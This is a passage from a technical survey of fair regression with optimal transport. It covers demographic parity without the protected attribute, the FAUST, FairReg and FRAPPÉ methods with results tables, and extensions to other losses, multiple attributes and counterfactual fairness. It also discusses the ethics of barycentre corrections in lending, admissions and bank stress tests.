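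Counting the protected attribute as a feature recovers the aware setting. Everyone in group 1 then has $\Delta=1/p_1$ and everyone in group 2 has $\Delta=-1/p_2$. The matching cost becomes $p_1p_2(h_1-h_2)^2$, so matching by rank is optimal, and the common value is $p_1h_1+p_2h_2$, as in the formula for $g^*$. Generali Lince and colleagues add an intermediate case in which the model can use a noisy record of the group as another feature. The solution moves towards the aware one as the record becomes more reliable.

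Both papers leave open the case of more than two groups, where there is no single difference to split into positive and negative parts. Even for two groups, the matching usually has no explicit formula and has to be computed numerically.

In the aware setting, applying a cut-off to $g^*$ always gives the best fair yes-or-no decisions. This can fail in the unaware setting. Suppose a lender gains the difference between an accepted applicant's salary and a cut-off, and must accept equal shares of both groups. Among the four occupations, the best choice is to accept technicians and nurses but reject pilots at a cut-off of 35, and to accept pilots and nurses but reject technicians at a cut-off of 49.5. No single set of predictions can produce both decisions, because a prediction for pilots above 49.5 is also above 35. Divol and Gaucher call a problem "nested" if such reversals never occur. They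 prove that the best fair predictor gives the best fair decision at every cut-off only in nested problems.

### Why order within groups breaks

The aware correction never reverses the order of two people in the same group. Divol and Gaucher prove that if $f^*$ is unfair and no combination of features reveals the group with certainty, every fair unaware predictor breaks within-group order, meaning that a strictly higher $f^*$ does not always lead to a strictly higher fair prediction for people in the same group.

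Their proof uses transport maps, but a shorter argument shows the idea. Suppose that a fair predictor $f$ keeps the order of $f^*$ within each group. Every combination of features occurs in both groups, so an order that holds within one group holds for the whole population. People with different values of $f^*$ then have different values of $f$, so $f^*$ is a function of $f$. Since $f$ is independent of group, $f^*$ must be too, which contradicts the assumption that $f^*$ is unfair.

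The strict definition matters because predicting the same value for everyone is fair and reverses nobody. A fair predictor can avoid reversals by giving many people equal predictions, but this discards a lot of information. The prediction can change only at values of $f^*$ where the two groups' distribution functions meet. For $N(50,10^2)$ and $N(40,5^2)$, they meet only at 30, with about 2% of each group below, so the predictor can use at most two values, one for the lowest 2% of each group and one for everybody else.

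Reversals can hurt the people the correction is meant to help. In the four-occupation example, group 2 has the lower average salary. About one pilot in six belongs to group 2, and the predictions for these pilots fall from 60 to 32.7, below those for technicians in the same group. Divol and Gaucher warn that highly qualified members of a protected group could be harmed in this way.

### The model infers the attribute it may not use

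The signed density is a rescaled probability of group membership:

$$\Delta(x)=\frac{\mathbb{P}(S=1\mid X=x)-p_1}{p_1p_2}.$$

A model that uses $\Delta$ therefore contains an estimate of each person's group. Divol and Gaucher describe this as indirect disparate treatment. Two people with the same ordinary prediction can get different fair predictions because of a feature unrelated to salary, such as a hobby more common in one group. Zachary Lipton and colleagues saw this pattern in simulations in 2018, and Divol and Gaucher explain why the most accurate fair predictor produces it. An organisation can avoid inferring the group by using only features with the same joint distribution in both groups, but it then loses the information in the other features.

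Exact parity without the attribute can also add a lot of error when the original gap is small. Parity requires $\Delta$ to average to zero among people with the same prediction, and dividing every $\Delta$ by ten doesn't change that condition. Suppose the five districts keep their populations and salaries, but the groups become more alike, so that every $\Delta$ shrinks to a tenth. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between the groups' ordinary predictions falls from 0.30 to 0.03. The best fair unaware rule is still 51, 38 and 32, and it still adds 56.4 to the squared error. A correction that used the group would add only 1.4. For small gaps, an unaware model probably needs a tolerance instead of exact parity.

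### The FAUST algorithm

In May 2026 Generali Lince and colleagues turned the matching problem into an algorithm called FAUST. It corrects an existing model in five steps.

1. Train a regression model $\hat f$ for the outcome and a classifier for the probability of belonging to each group. Both use only the features $x$.
2. For a sample of $n$ people, compute $\hat f$ and the estimated density $\hat\Delta$. People with positive $\hat\Delta$ form one side and people with negative $\hat\Delta$ the other. Anyone within a millionth of zero keeps their prediction.
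3. Weight each person by $|\hat\Delta|$ and rescale the weights to sum to 1 on each side. The weighting makes a sample of the whole population represent $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$.
4. Compute the cost of every possible match between the two sides and find the cheapest overall matching with an exact solver. Each person's target is the average of the common values for their matches, weighted by how much of the person's weight goes to each.
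5. Train a random forest to predict the target from $\hat f$ and $\hat\Delta$. For a new person, compute these two numbers and apply the forest.

Changing the matching cost and the common value gives partial fairness under a Wasserstein or total variation penalty. The Wasserstein version divides the gap between two matched people by $1+\lambda(|d_1|+|d_2|)$. This factor varies between pairs here, whereas in the aware setting it is the same for every pair. With $\lambda=0.5$, the gap between North and South shrinks from 20 to about 10, and the gap between East and West from 15 to 9.

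### FairReg and FRAPPÉ

Generali Lince and colleagues compared FAUST with two other methods that correct a trained model without access to group membership. The first, FairReg, comes from *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2024). It restricts predictions to a grid and draws each person's prediction from a probability distribution over the grid values. Parity then requires each grid value to have the same average probability in every group, which gives a finite set of linear equations in the probabilities. The squared error is also linear in them.

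FairReg adds a small reward for randomness, which gives the solution an explicit form. The probability of predicting the grid value $y$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(\beta\big[a_y(x)-(f^*(x)-y)^2\big]\Big),$$

where a large $\beta$ means little randomness. The adjustment $a_y(x)$ raises or lowers the chance of $y$ according to how likely the person is to belong to each group, so FairReg infers the attribute as well. With all adjustments at zero, it favours the grid value closest to $f^*$. The algorithm then improves the adjustments step by step, using one unlabelled person at a time, and it needs neither that person's outcome nor their group. It can handle any number of groups and a separate tolerance for each.

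The second method comes from *FRAPPÉ* (Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues, 2023), which shows how to turn any training method with a fairness penalty into a correction applied after training. In the comparison, FRAPPÉ trained a small neural network to compute an amount to add to each prediction. The training minimised a combination of prediction error and a measure of the difference between the groups' distributions.

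### Why guessing the group fails

A simpler approach is to guess each person's group from their features and apply the aware formula to the guess. Generali Lince and colleagues give an example in which this plug-in method fails even though the base model is perfect. Two groups are equally large, and the outcome equals the single feature $x$. In group 1, $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in group 2 between 0.5 and 1. The best guess is group 1 when $x$ is at most 0.5 and group 2 when it is higher.

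The aware formula maps group 1 to $0.75x+0.25$ and group 2 to $1.5x-0.5$, which spreads both groups evenly between 0.25 and 1. But when group membership is guessed, members of group 1 with $x$ above 0.5 also get $1.5x-0.5$. A prediction of at least 0.625 then requires $x\ge0.75$, which holds for half of group 2 but only a quarter of group 1. The correction reduces the KS distance only from 0.5 to 0.25.

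The method applies one increasing function to everyone with the same guessed group, so it cannot remove a difference between the actual groups within that guessed group. Requiring parity between the guessed groups does not help either. In a second example, predictions satisfy that requirement exactly, yet the predictions for 40% of one actual group and 60% of the other fall in the same interval. FAUST avoids the problem by weighting the matching by each person's probability of membership instead of assigning anyone to a group.

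### Results on students and communities

Generali Lince and colleagues tested the methods on the law-school grades and community crime rates used in earlier experiments. They compared White and non-White students, and communities with and without a White majority. A linear regression made the ordinary predictions, and a logistic regression estimated the group probabilities. The table gives averages over ten random splits, with each method set to full parity. Each value is divided by the uncorrected model's value, so 1.05 means 5% more squared error and 0.11 means 11% of the gap remains.

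| Method | Law School: squared error | Law School: $W_2$ | Law School: KS | Communities: squared error | Communities: $W_2$ | Communities: KS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAUST | 1.05 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 1.90 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| FairReg | 1.06 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| FRAPPÉ | 1.52 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 2.37 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Plug-in, guessed group | 1.03 | 0.37 | 0.44 | 1.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
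| Plug-in, averaged over group probabilities | 1.02 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 1.49 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Aware correction | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 1.64 | 0.13 | 0.17 |

FAUST's clearest advantage over FairReg is a smaller $W_2$. Their KS distances are nearly equal, and on Law School the test set is probably too small to detect any remaining unfairness in either method by this measure. It has about 4,100 students, about 640 of them non-White, so even an exactly fair predictor would have a KS distance of about 0.04 by chance, which is close to FAUST's result.

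The evidence on accuracy is weaker. In a second set of runs on Communities, again with linear regression, FairReg had a slightly lower squared error (0.043) than FAUST (0.045). The aware correction had an error of 0.050, although in theory it should be the most accurate of the three. Communities has fewer than 2,000 records, and differences of this size probably reflect the particular splits.

Both plug-in methods had lower errors than FAUST because they removed less of the gap. They were even worse at reducing the gap on census data, where the task was to predict age with parity between men and women. Guessing the group left 85% of the original $W_2$, and averaging over the group probabilities increased it by 10%.

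On Law School, the ordinary model has a squared error of about 0.009, only slightly better than the 0.0101 from predicting the average grade for everyone. FAUST's 5% increase in error therefore loses roughly half or more of the accuracy gained from the features. On Communities it loses about two-thirds. FRAPPÉ did worse than the constant prediction on Law School and about as badly on Communities, and unlike the constant prediction, it did not achieve parity.

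### Running time and guarantees

On Communities, FAUST trained in 0.35 seconds and FairReg in 9.8. The ratio between their times was smaller on Law School (31 seconds against 110) and smallest on the census data (92 against 160). FRAPPÉ took less than 0.3 seconds on all three. FairReg's times depend on how often it goes through the unlabelled data, which Generali Lince and colleagues set at 60 passes. Its theory covers a single pass, but its inventors had found that repeated passes improve the results.

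The exact matching in FAUST is slow for large samples because its worst-case time grows slightly faster than the cube of the sample size. The whole correction took 15 seconds for 10,000 people, 100 seconds for 20,000 and about 45 minutes for 50,000. A faster version matches random batches separately and averages the resulting predictors. On 200,000 simulated people, the matching took about 4 seconds with batches of 500 and about 17 minutes with batches of 10,000, and the two batch sizes gave almost the same error and $W_2$.

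FAUST has no finite-sample guarantee. Generali Lince and colleagues expect the matching step to converge quickly, because it works with two numbers per person however many features the model has, but they leave the proof to future work. Their argument assumes that $\hat f$ and $\hat\Delta$ are accurate, which can still be hard to achieve when there are many features.

If $f^*$ and the group probabilities are known, FairReg's violation of the parity tolerances has a guaranteed bound that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, ignoring logarithms, where $T$ is the number of unlabelled records. The bound on its extra squared error over the most accurate non-random predictor that meets tolerances half as large shrinks at the same rate. If the organisation has to estimate the group probabilities, the bound on the violation increases by the root-mean-square error in the ratios of those probabilities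 to the groups' population shares.

An aware correction comes close to parity however poor the base model is, but an unaware one needs an accurate group classifier to do so. Generali Lince and colleagues showed this by adding random noise to FAUST's inputs. Noise in the ordinary predictions raised the squared error but left the groups' distributions close together, whereas noise in the group probabilities hardly changed the squared error but let the gap between the groups grow back towards its original size. An organisation that monitored only accuracy would miss the wider gap, and detecting it requires a test sample with recorded groups.

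## Other losses, several attributes and conditional criteria

In the aware setting, the best fair predictor $g^*$ takes a person's rank within their group and returns the weighted average of the groups' predictions at that rank. The proof assumes squared error, one protected attribute, one predicted number, and parity across whole groups. A different loss usually requires replacing only the average. Ranks are no longer available when predicting several numbers at once, and some fairness criteria rule out rank-based corrections.

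### When ranks still determine the best prediction

Squared error suits someone who wants to predict the average outcome. An insurer setting aside reserves may want the 75th percentile instead, and an analyst whose records contain a few enormous salaries may prefer absolute error, which gives them less influence. Feng and colleagues look for the most accurate fair predictor under a general loss $L(q,y)$, the penalty for predicting $q$ when the outcome is $y$. Here $f^*$ is the best prediction without a fairness requirement, which under absolute loss is the median outcome. They assume that the outcome depends on the features and the group only through $f^*$. The expected loss from predicting $q$ for someone with original prediction $x$ is then

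$$C(x,q)=\mathbb{E}[L(q,Y)\mid f^*(X,S)=x].$$

This cost takes the place of squared distance in the transport problem. Matching equal ranks remains optimal if

$$\frac{\partial^2 C(x,q)}{\partial x\,\partial q}<0,$$

which means that raising the new prediction becomes cheaper, or saves more, as the original prediction rises. The swapping argument for squared error carries over. For original predictions $x<x'$ and targets $y<y'$, crossing the pairs costs more by

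$$C(x,y')+C(x',y)-C(x,y)-C(x',y')=-\int_x^{x'}\!\!\int_y^{y'}\frac{\partial^2 C(a,b)}{\partial a\,\partial b}\,db\,da>0.$$

For squared error the derivative is $-2$, and the right-hand side becomes $2(x'-x)(y'-y)$. So if the groups' $f^*$ distributions have no atoms, the best fair predictor is $Q(F_s(f^*(x,s)))$ for some non-decreasing function $Q$ that all groups share.

The condition holds for any strictly convex function of the prediction error, provided the noise is independent of the features and the group. It also holds for Poisson regression, which predicts counts, and for cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities.

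The assumption about $f^*$ is restrictive, because it fails if two people have the same median salary but one salary is much more uncertain. This difference in uncertainty can change the best common prediction under absolute loss, but not under squared error, where uncertainty adds the same amount to the loss whatever the prediction. Feng and colleagues leave open the case where both the level and the spread of outcomes vary.

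### What replaces the average

Since any $Q$ satisfies parity, we only have to find the best one. At any rank $u$, a share $p_s$ of the people belong to group $s$, and the expected loss is

$$\int_0^1\sum_s p_s\,C\big(Q_s(u),Q(u)\big)\,du.$$

We can therefore minimise the sum at each rank separately. The resulting function never decreases because, under the condition on $C$, the slope of the cost in $q$ falls as the original predictions $Q_s(u)$ rise, which moves the minimiser up.

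We pool the outcomes of everyone at rank $u$ and choose the single number that fits them best. Under squared error, that number is their mean. For cross-entropy, let $m=\sum_s p_sQ_s(u)$ be the average probability at that rank. The expected loss is $-m\log q-(1-m)\log(1-q)$, and its derivative, $(q-m)/(q(1-q))$, is zero at $q=m$, so the best prediction is again the weighted average. In Poisson regression, we average the expected counts. If two equally large groups have expected counts of 1 and 4 claims at some rank, the fair prediction is 2.5, even if the model uses logarithms internally.

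Under absolute loss, the best number is the median of the pooled outcomes, which has no general formula. In the running example, with $N(50,10^2)$ for group A (60% of the population) and $N(40,5^2)$ for group B, the original predictions at rank 0.84 are 60 for group A and 45 for group B. If salaries scatter normally around $f^*$ with a variance of 90, the pooled median is about 54.3, close to the mean of 54. If the variance is only 1, the median is about 59. Without noise it is 60, because 60% of the pooled people earn that.

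When outcomes are easy to predict, absolute loss moves the minority's predictions almost all the way to the majority's and hardly moves the majority's. The Wasserstein-1 barycentre that Jiang and colleagues used to minimise changed decisions has the same effect, because with two groups of unequal size it is the larger group's distribution.

### Learning the common function from outcomes

Chzhen and colleagues could insert estimated quantile functions into a formula. For a median or another percentile, the formula would also require the distribution of the noise, which $f^*$ doesn't reveal. Feng and colleagues estimate $Q$ directly from outcomes instead:

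1. Fit a separate model for each group under the chosen loss.
2. On a second set of labelled records, compute everyone's within-group rank, pool the groups, and fit one non-decreasing function from rank to outcome under the same loss.

The second step can use smooth splines or isotonic regression, which finds the best non-decreasing step function. Although this step needs outcomes, unlike the correction of Chzhen and colleagues, it repairs a base model that ranks people correctly but predicts the wrong amounts.

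Suppose the best $Q$ has $k\ge2$ bounded derivatives and the group models' errors are of order $r_n$, with thin tails. The root-mean-square distance from the best fair predictor is then at most of order

$$\max\Big\{\big(r_n\sqrt{\ln n}\big)^{\frac{2k+1}{2k+3}},\ n^{-\frac{2k+1}{2(2k+3)}}\Big\}.$$

With two derivatives and 10,000 records, the second term is about 0.04, ignoring constants. The theorem also requires a loss with bounded first and second derivatives. Absolute loss has a kink, so it falls only under a weaker theorem that guarantees convergence but not a rate.

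Feng and colleagues tested the method on the crime data from US communities, this time divided into four groups, predicting the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the crime rate. Over 100 random splits, it had a lower loss than an earlier fair method by Liu and colleagues (2022) and kept the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance low. The earlier method finds the fair predictor closest in squared distance to the ordinary percentile predictions, which is generally not the one with the lowest percentile loss. It also needs a separate quantile function for each group, which is unstable when the group is small.

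A second experiment used data on 12,766 people in a US health and retirement survey to predict how many daily activities each person needed help with, while requiring parity by marital status. It compared the method only with ordinary Poisson regression, so it shows that the correction works but not that it beats other fair methods. All the experiments used the same records for both steps, although the theory requires separate records for each.

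### From fair regression to fair classification

When the outcome is yes or no, $f^*$ is the probability of a yes. Without a fairness constraint, the most accurate classifier accepts everyone with $f^*\ge\tfrac12$. *Fair learning with Wasserstein barycenters for non-decomposable performance measures* (Gaucher, Schreuder and Chzhen, 2023) proves that the most accurate classifier under demographic parity accepts everyone with $g^*\ge\tfrac12$. The proof assumes that the probabilities in each group have a continuous distribution over an interval.

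A short argument shows why. Accepting someone with probability $\eta$ instead of rejecting them changes the expected accuracy by $2\eta-1$. Parity requires the same acceptance rate in every group, and the best people to accept are those with the highest probabilities. If we raise the common rate until it includes people at rank $u$, their contribution to accuracy is

$$\sum_s p_s\big(2Q_s(u)-1\big)=2Q^*(u)-1.$$

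It pays to continue for as long as $Q^*(u)\ge\tfrac12$, and $Q^*(u)$ is the fair prediction at that rank.

For example, suppose that the probability of repaying a loan is spread evenly between 0.4 and 1 in a group with 60% of the applicants, and between 0 and 0.6 in the other group. The unconstrained classifier accepts 83% of the first group and 17% of the second. The fair probabilities run from 0.24 to 0.84, so the fair classifier accepts the top 57% of each group, which means applicants with original probabilities above 0.66 in the first group and above 0.26 in the second. Accuracy falls from 71.7% to 65.3%.

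Gaucher and colleagues also bound the loss of accuracy by the square root of $\mathcal U(f^*)$, the unfairness measure that Chzhen and Schreuder introduced. Here the bound is 19.6 percentage points, about three times the actual loss of 6.4 points, because many predictions move without crossing one half.

The theorem implies that extending parity from the cut-off of one half to every cut-off does not make decisions at one half less accurate. This is consistent with the earlier salary example, where parity at one cut-off added far less squared error than full parity, because squared error also counts changes to predictions that leave every decision the same.

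The result extends to other measures of performance, with a different cut-off for $g^*$. One is the F1 score, which combines the share of accepted people who are positive with the share of positive people who are accepted. Its best cut-off $\theta$ solves

$$\theta\,\mathbb{P}(Y=1)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max\{g^*-\theta,0\}\big].$$

In the loan example $\theta$ is about 0.36, and the classifier accepts the top 80% of each group. Without access to the protected attribute, the link between regression and classification holds only in the nested problems that Divol and Gaucher identified.

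### Several protected attributes

An organisation may want parity by both sex and race, but parity for each attribute separately is not enough to protect people at their intersection. Suppose that four equally large groups have different predicted salaries, around 60 for White men and non-White women and around 40 for White women and non-White men. Men and women then have the same distribution of predictions, as do White and non-White people, but predictions for White men and non-White women are still about 20 higher than for the other two groups.

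The direct solution is to treat each combination as a separate group and use the barycentre of all four distributions. The 2020 theorem then applies unchanged. But the number of groups multiplies with each attribute. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 groups, so a sample of 10,000 people would average about ten per group.

Hu, Ratz and Charpentier (2023), in *A Sequentially Fair Mechanism for Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, proposed correcting for one attribute at a time. They argue that the order of correction does not affect the final predictions, and that these predictions equal the barycentre of all the combinations of attributes. Fernandes Machado, Grondin and colleagues (2025), in *EquiPy*, repeat the claim and provide software for the method.

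The proof relies on the fact that averaging group averages with the right weights gives the overall average. For one-dimensional distributions, we can merge men's and women's distributions within each race and then merge the two results, or start with race, and reach the same barycentre. This argument involves ranking people within combinations of attributes, such as White women. But the formula in both papers ranks them within a single attribute at each step, for example first among all women and then among all White people. The two procedures can give different results, and the order of the attributes can matter in the second.

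In the following example, sex and race are correlated, and predictions are almost equal within each combination of the two. The table gives the average prediction after each procedure.

| Combination | Share | Original | Sex, then race | Race, then sex | Barycentre of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 40% | 60 | 49.4 | 49.4 | 50 |
| White women | 10% | 50 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 50 |
| Non-White men | 10% | 50 | 47.5 | 52.5 | 50 |
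| Non-White women | 40% | 40 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 50 |

White women gain if the predictions are corrected for sex first and lose if they are corrected for race first. The second correction also partly undoes the first. After correcting for sex and then race, women average 51 and men 49, so parity by sex no longer holds. These problems disappear if the attributes are independent and each shifts predictions by a fixed amount.

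They seem to have been small in the main test by Hu and colleagues, who predicted log income for 600,041 people in ten US states. Correcting for gender and race raised the mean squared error from 0.547 to 0.596 and cut unfairness from 0.378 to 0.019. Gender and race are probably close to independent among working adults. But the unfairness measure adds up the gaps for each attribute separately, so it could not have detected a gap like the one in the four-group example. The direct method would also have been feasible, because there were only four combinations of gender and race and about 96,000 unlabelled records.

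Correcting for only one attribute can make some people worse off. In the same data, correcting only for race lowered the average prediction for women outside the minority, while correcting for gender raised it. Hu and colleagues suggest combining a full correction for race with a partial one for gender, chosen so that women's average prediction stays the same.

### Predicting several numbers

If a model predicts both salary and hours worked, parity requires the pair of predictions to have the same joint distribution in every group. *Multi-Output Distributional Fairness via Post-Processing* (2024) shows that under squared error the best fair predictor still uses an optimal transport map to move each group's predictions to the barycentre of the group distributions. Mixing the original and fair predictions with weight $\sqrt\alpha$ also remains the best partial correction, because the proof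 of this result does not use ranks.

The simple formula does not extend to pairs of numbers, because they have no natural order. Suppose that half of group 1 gets the prediction $(0,0)$ and half gets $(1,1)$, while group 2 is split equally between $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. Each number separately satisfies parity, yet the pair reveals the group. Since $(0,0)$ is equally far from $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$, it can be matched with either. The first matching gives the common predictions $(0,\tfrac12)$ and $(1,\tfrac12)$, and the second gives $(\tfrac12,0)$ and $(\tfrac12,1)$, so the barycentre isn't unique. It is unique if one of the distributions has a density, but the maps still have to be computed by numerical optimisation. *Fair Data Representation for Machine Learning at the Pareto Frontier* (2022) identifies the lack of efficient methods for this as the main practical obstacle.

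Hu and colleagues note that the average-of-averages property also fails in several dimensions. Merging groups one pair at a time can therefore give a different result from merging them all at once, even when no ranks are involved.

### Counterfactual fairness

Demographic parity compares whole groups, whereas counterfactual fairness concerns how a model would have treated the same person had they belonged to another group. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) connects the two with a causal model of students' grades. Each student has an ability $V$ that is independent of group. Ability and group influence the features $X$, such as homework marks, and the features influence the later grade.

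To construct the counterfactual, we work out a student's ability from their features and group, switch the group, and draw new features from those of students with the same ability in the new group. The model then predicts from the new features. Because these features also depend on chance, such as having a noisy neighbour, we compare distributions of predictions. Counterfactual fairness therefore means that predictions have the same distribution in every group at each level of ability, which is demographic parity conditional on $V$.

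The 2020 theorem now applies at each level of ability, with each student ranked among members of their own group who have the same ability. Since ability has the same distribution in every group, parity at each level implies overall parity, but not the reverse.

A simulation by Generali Lince and colleagues shows the difference between correcting predictions overall and correcting them at each level of ability. Ability is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Apart from random influences, outcomes rise one-for-one with ability in one group and fall one-for-one in the other. The overall correction only shifts each group's predictions by half a unit, so predictions for the most able students still differ between the groups by one unit on average. By the formula for the added error, this correction adds 0.25 to the squared error and leaves a quarter of the counterfactual unfairness. Parity at each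 level of ability adds 0.33. An earlier approach to counterfactual fairness, which discards the features and predicts from ability alone, adds 0.42. The measured errors agree closely with these values.

Few students share exactly the same ability, so the algorithm divides ability into $L$ intervals and applies the sorted-list method within each. Narrower intervals group more similar students but contain fewer of them. If the distribution of predictions changes smoothly with ability, the best compromise is about $n^{1/3}$ intervals, ignoring logarithmic factors and constants. Unfairness and excess error then both shrink at the rate $n^{-1/3}$. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the best fair predictor at a faster rate in general.

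The rate is slow and applies to a squared distance, so halving the distance itself takes about 64 times as much data. The constants are also large. For two groups, predictions between $-1$ and 1, and a smoothness constant of 1, the bound on unfairness is uninformative below roughly 2.6 million records.

The largest difficulty is obtaining $V$, because the theory assumes a known function that recovers ability exactly from features and group. In a test on law students' first-year grades, Generali Lince and colleagues estimated $V$ in two ways, with an explicit causal model and with a variational autoencoder (a neural network that learns hidden variables). The table gives each result as a fraction of the uncorrected model's value.

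| Estimate of ability | Method | Root-mean-square error | Gap at equal ability | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | Ability alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| Causal model | Overall parity | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.0046 |
| Causal model | Parity at equal ability | 1.054 | 0.0091 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder | Ability alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Autoencoder | Overall parity | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.0068 |
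| Autoencoder | Parity at equal ability | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |

With the causal model, parity at equal ability nearly eliminates both gaps. With the autoencoder, it leaves 77% of the overall gap between Black and White students. If the estimated ability were independent of race and the correction had worked at every ability level, this gap would not remain, so the estimate probably includes much of the racial difference. Under the same estimate, overall parity increases the gap at equal ability to more than 16 times its original size. Which correction counts as fair therefore depends on an ability estimate that the data alone cannot validate.

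### Equalised odds

Equalised odds is also a conditional criterion. It requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group among people with the same outcome. Because the outcome is unknown when the prediction is made, the model cannot use a separate transport map for each outcome.

Demographic parity does not imply equalised odds. In the running example with a noise variance of 90, the original predictions for people who actually earn 50 average 50 in A and 42.2 in B, where someone earning 50 has probably been lucky. The barycentre correction changes these averages to 46 and 49.5, reversing the gap. Moving every prediction 69% of the way to the barycentre would equalise the two averages, but the fraction needed is 53% for people who earn 40 and 80% for those who earn 60.

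No pair of strictly increasing maps, one for each group, achieves equalised odds here. When the outcome rises by 10, predictions rise by 0.76 standard deviations of their scatter in A but only 0.49 in B. If the maps match the two groups' normal distributions at one outcome, A's map must equal a linear function followed by B's map, and a linear function preserves these ratios. Adding random noise to A's predictions could make them as uninformative as B's, but it would not improve B's.

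Optimal transport methods have made more progress for yes-or-no decisions than for regression. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) adjusts a regression model's scores to make decisions fairer at every cut-off, under criteria that include equalised odds. In January 2026, Feng and colleagues listed extending the barycentre approach to equalised odds in regression as an open problem.

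## Effects on individuals, calibration and lawful use

The barycentre correction gives the same prediction to people who have the same within-group rank. In the running example, predicted salaries in thousands of euros follow $N(50,10^2)$ in group A (60% of the population) and $N(40,5^2)$ in group B. A member of A with a predicted salary of 60 and a member of B with 45 both have rank 0.84, so both receive a corrected prediction of 54. The 2020 theorem proves that no other predictor with demographic parity is more accurate, but not that these two people deserve the same prediction.

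### Do equal ranks deserve equal predictions?

The main argument in favour relies on a distinction between people's true qualities and what the records show. Zehlike and colleagues take this distinction from Friedler and colleagues, who in 2016 proposed a "construct space" containing everyone's true qualities. Nobody can observe this space, so its relation to the data has to be assumed. Under the "we're all equal" assumption, true qualities have the same distribution in every group. Treating equal ranks equally also requires assuming that discrimination or faulty measurement did not change the order within each group. If both assumptions hold, the two people at rank 0.84 are equally qualified.

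The history of US mortgage lending shows why people find the argument plausible and where it becomes difficult. As Charpentier and colleagues recount, a federal agency surveyed more than 200 cities in 1935 and outlined in red the neighbourhoods it considered riskiest for lenders. In the 1970s, sociologists noticed that the red areas, where insurers did not want to offer cover, had a high proportion of Black residents. But these areas also had many dilapidated houses, which are a worse risk whoever lives in them. Lack of credit may have been one reason why owners did not repair them. In that case the records are accurate, but discrimination still helped to cause the difference in risk. A defender of parity would then have to argue that today's residents should not be disadvantaged by past discrimination, rather than that the data are wrong.

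Charpentier and colleagues also summarise two objections to affirmative action from the philosopher Louis Pojman. The first is that society owes compensation only to individuals, for harm they themselves suffered, and the second is that it should distribute goods by merit. The first objection applies directly to the barycentre, which gives the same increase to everyone at a given rank in B, whether or not an employer discriminated against them.

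Zehlike and colleagues allow for both views by letting the decision maker move predictions only part of the way to the barycentre. They suggest moving further when there is more reason to suspect the records. They also suggest moving further for decisions that shape people's future opportunities, such as college admissions and scholarships, than for decisions that mainly reward past performance, such as awards. They warn that if a usually disadvantaged group scores above the barycentre, a strong correction takes away part of its advantage.

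### Bank stress tests

Group differences are plainly relevant in bank stress tests. In these tests, the US Federal Reserve projects how much each large bank would lose in a severe recession and requires it to hold enough capital to cover the loss. The Federal Reserve uses the same models for all banks, on the principle that "two firms with the same portfolio receive the same results for that portfolio". *Should Bank Stress Tests Be Fair?* (Glasserman and Li, 2023) examines whether fair regression methods could improve these models, treating the bank's identity as the protected attribute.

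They reject the barycentre for this purpose, concluding that it "goes too far in leveling differences". The barycentre measures the riskiness of each bank's portfolio against that bank's own usual range, so a bank with safe loans and a bank with risky loans get the same distribution of projected losses. It also violates the Federal Reserve's principle, because the projection depends on which bank holds the portfolio.

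An invented example shows how badly this can go. Suppose the share of overdue loans averages 2% at Bank 1 and 4% at Bank 2, with a standard deviation over time of one percentage point at each. Bank 1's loss rate equals its share of overdue loans. Bank 2 monitors its borrowers poorly and loses two percentage points more than Bank 1 would on the same portfolio. The banks have equal weight.

| Method | Average projection, Bank 1 | Average projection, Bank 2 | Bank 1 with 3% overdue | Bank 2 with 3% overdue |
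|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each bank | 2% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| One pooled regression | 2.5% | 5.5% | 4% | 4% |
| Formal equality of opportunity | 3% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Barycentre | 4% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

When Bank 1 and Bank 2 both have 3% of their loans overdue, the barycentre projects a higher loss for Bank 1, the better-run bank, because 3% is unusually high for Bank 1 and unusually low for Bank 2.

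Glasserman and Li also criticise the pooled regression, which ignores the banks' identities. In the example, it adds 1.5 points of loss for each point of overdue loans, although the true effect is 1 point at both banks. This happens because overdue loans are more common at Bank 2 and so serve partly as a proxy for the bank's identity. Glasserman and Li prefer formal equality of opportunity, a method from earlier work by Johnson, Foster and Stine. It fits a regression with a separate constant for each bank, centred so that the constants average zero, and then discards these constants when making projections. This recovers the true effect of 1 and treats equal portfolios equally, but it does not produce demographic parity.

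The argument doesn't automatically carry over to people. Glasserman and Li themselves say it is important for hiring decisions to be independent of race and gender. But the same choice arises whenever groups differ in a feature such as work experience. The barycentre removes the difference in predicted salary that experience explains, whereas formal equality of opportunity keeps it and removes only the direct effect of the group. Using the barycentre therefore requires a reason to treat the difference in experience as irrelevant or unjust.

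### Who gains and who loses

In the running example, the correction lowers predictions for about 98% of group A and raises them for about 98% of group B. The changes are largest for the highest predictions. Two people from different groups who both have an original prediction of 50,000 euros receive corrected predictions that are 16,000 euros apart.

Zehlike and colleagues give an extreme example from college admissions. Two groups of equal size have score distributions of the same shape, but one runs from 0 to 0.5 and the other from 0.5 to 1. After the correction, both run from 0.25 to 0.75. The best applicant in the lower group and the worst in the higher group both originally scored about 0.5, but the first now has 0.75 and the second 0.25. If the college admits the top half of all applicants, it takes the upper half of each group. Every rejected member of the higher group then had a better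 original score than every admitted member of the lower group.

An organisation could avoid lowering anyone's prediction by giving everybody the higher of the two groups' predictions at their rank. In the running example, this still satisfies parity, but it raises the average prediction from 46 to about 50 and adds about 50 to the squared error, compared with 30 for the barycentre method. An employer who paid the predicted salaries would spend almost 9% more, whereas the barycentre method keeps the total unchanged by lowering A's predictions.

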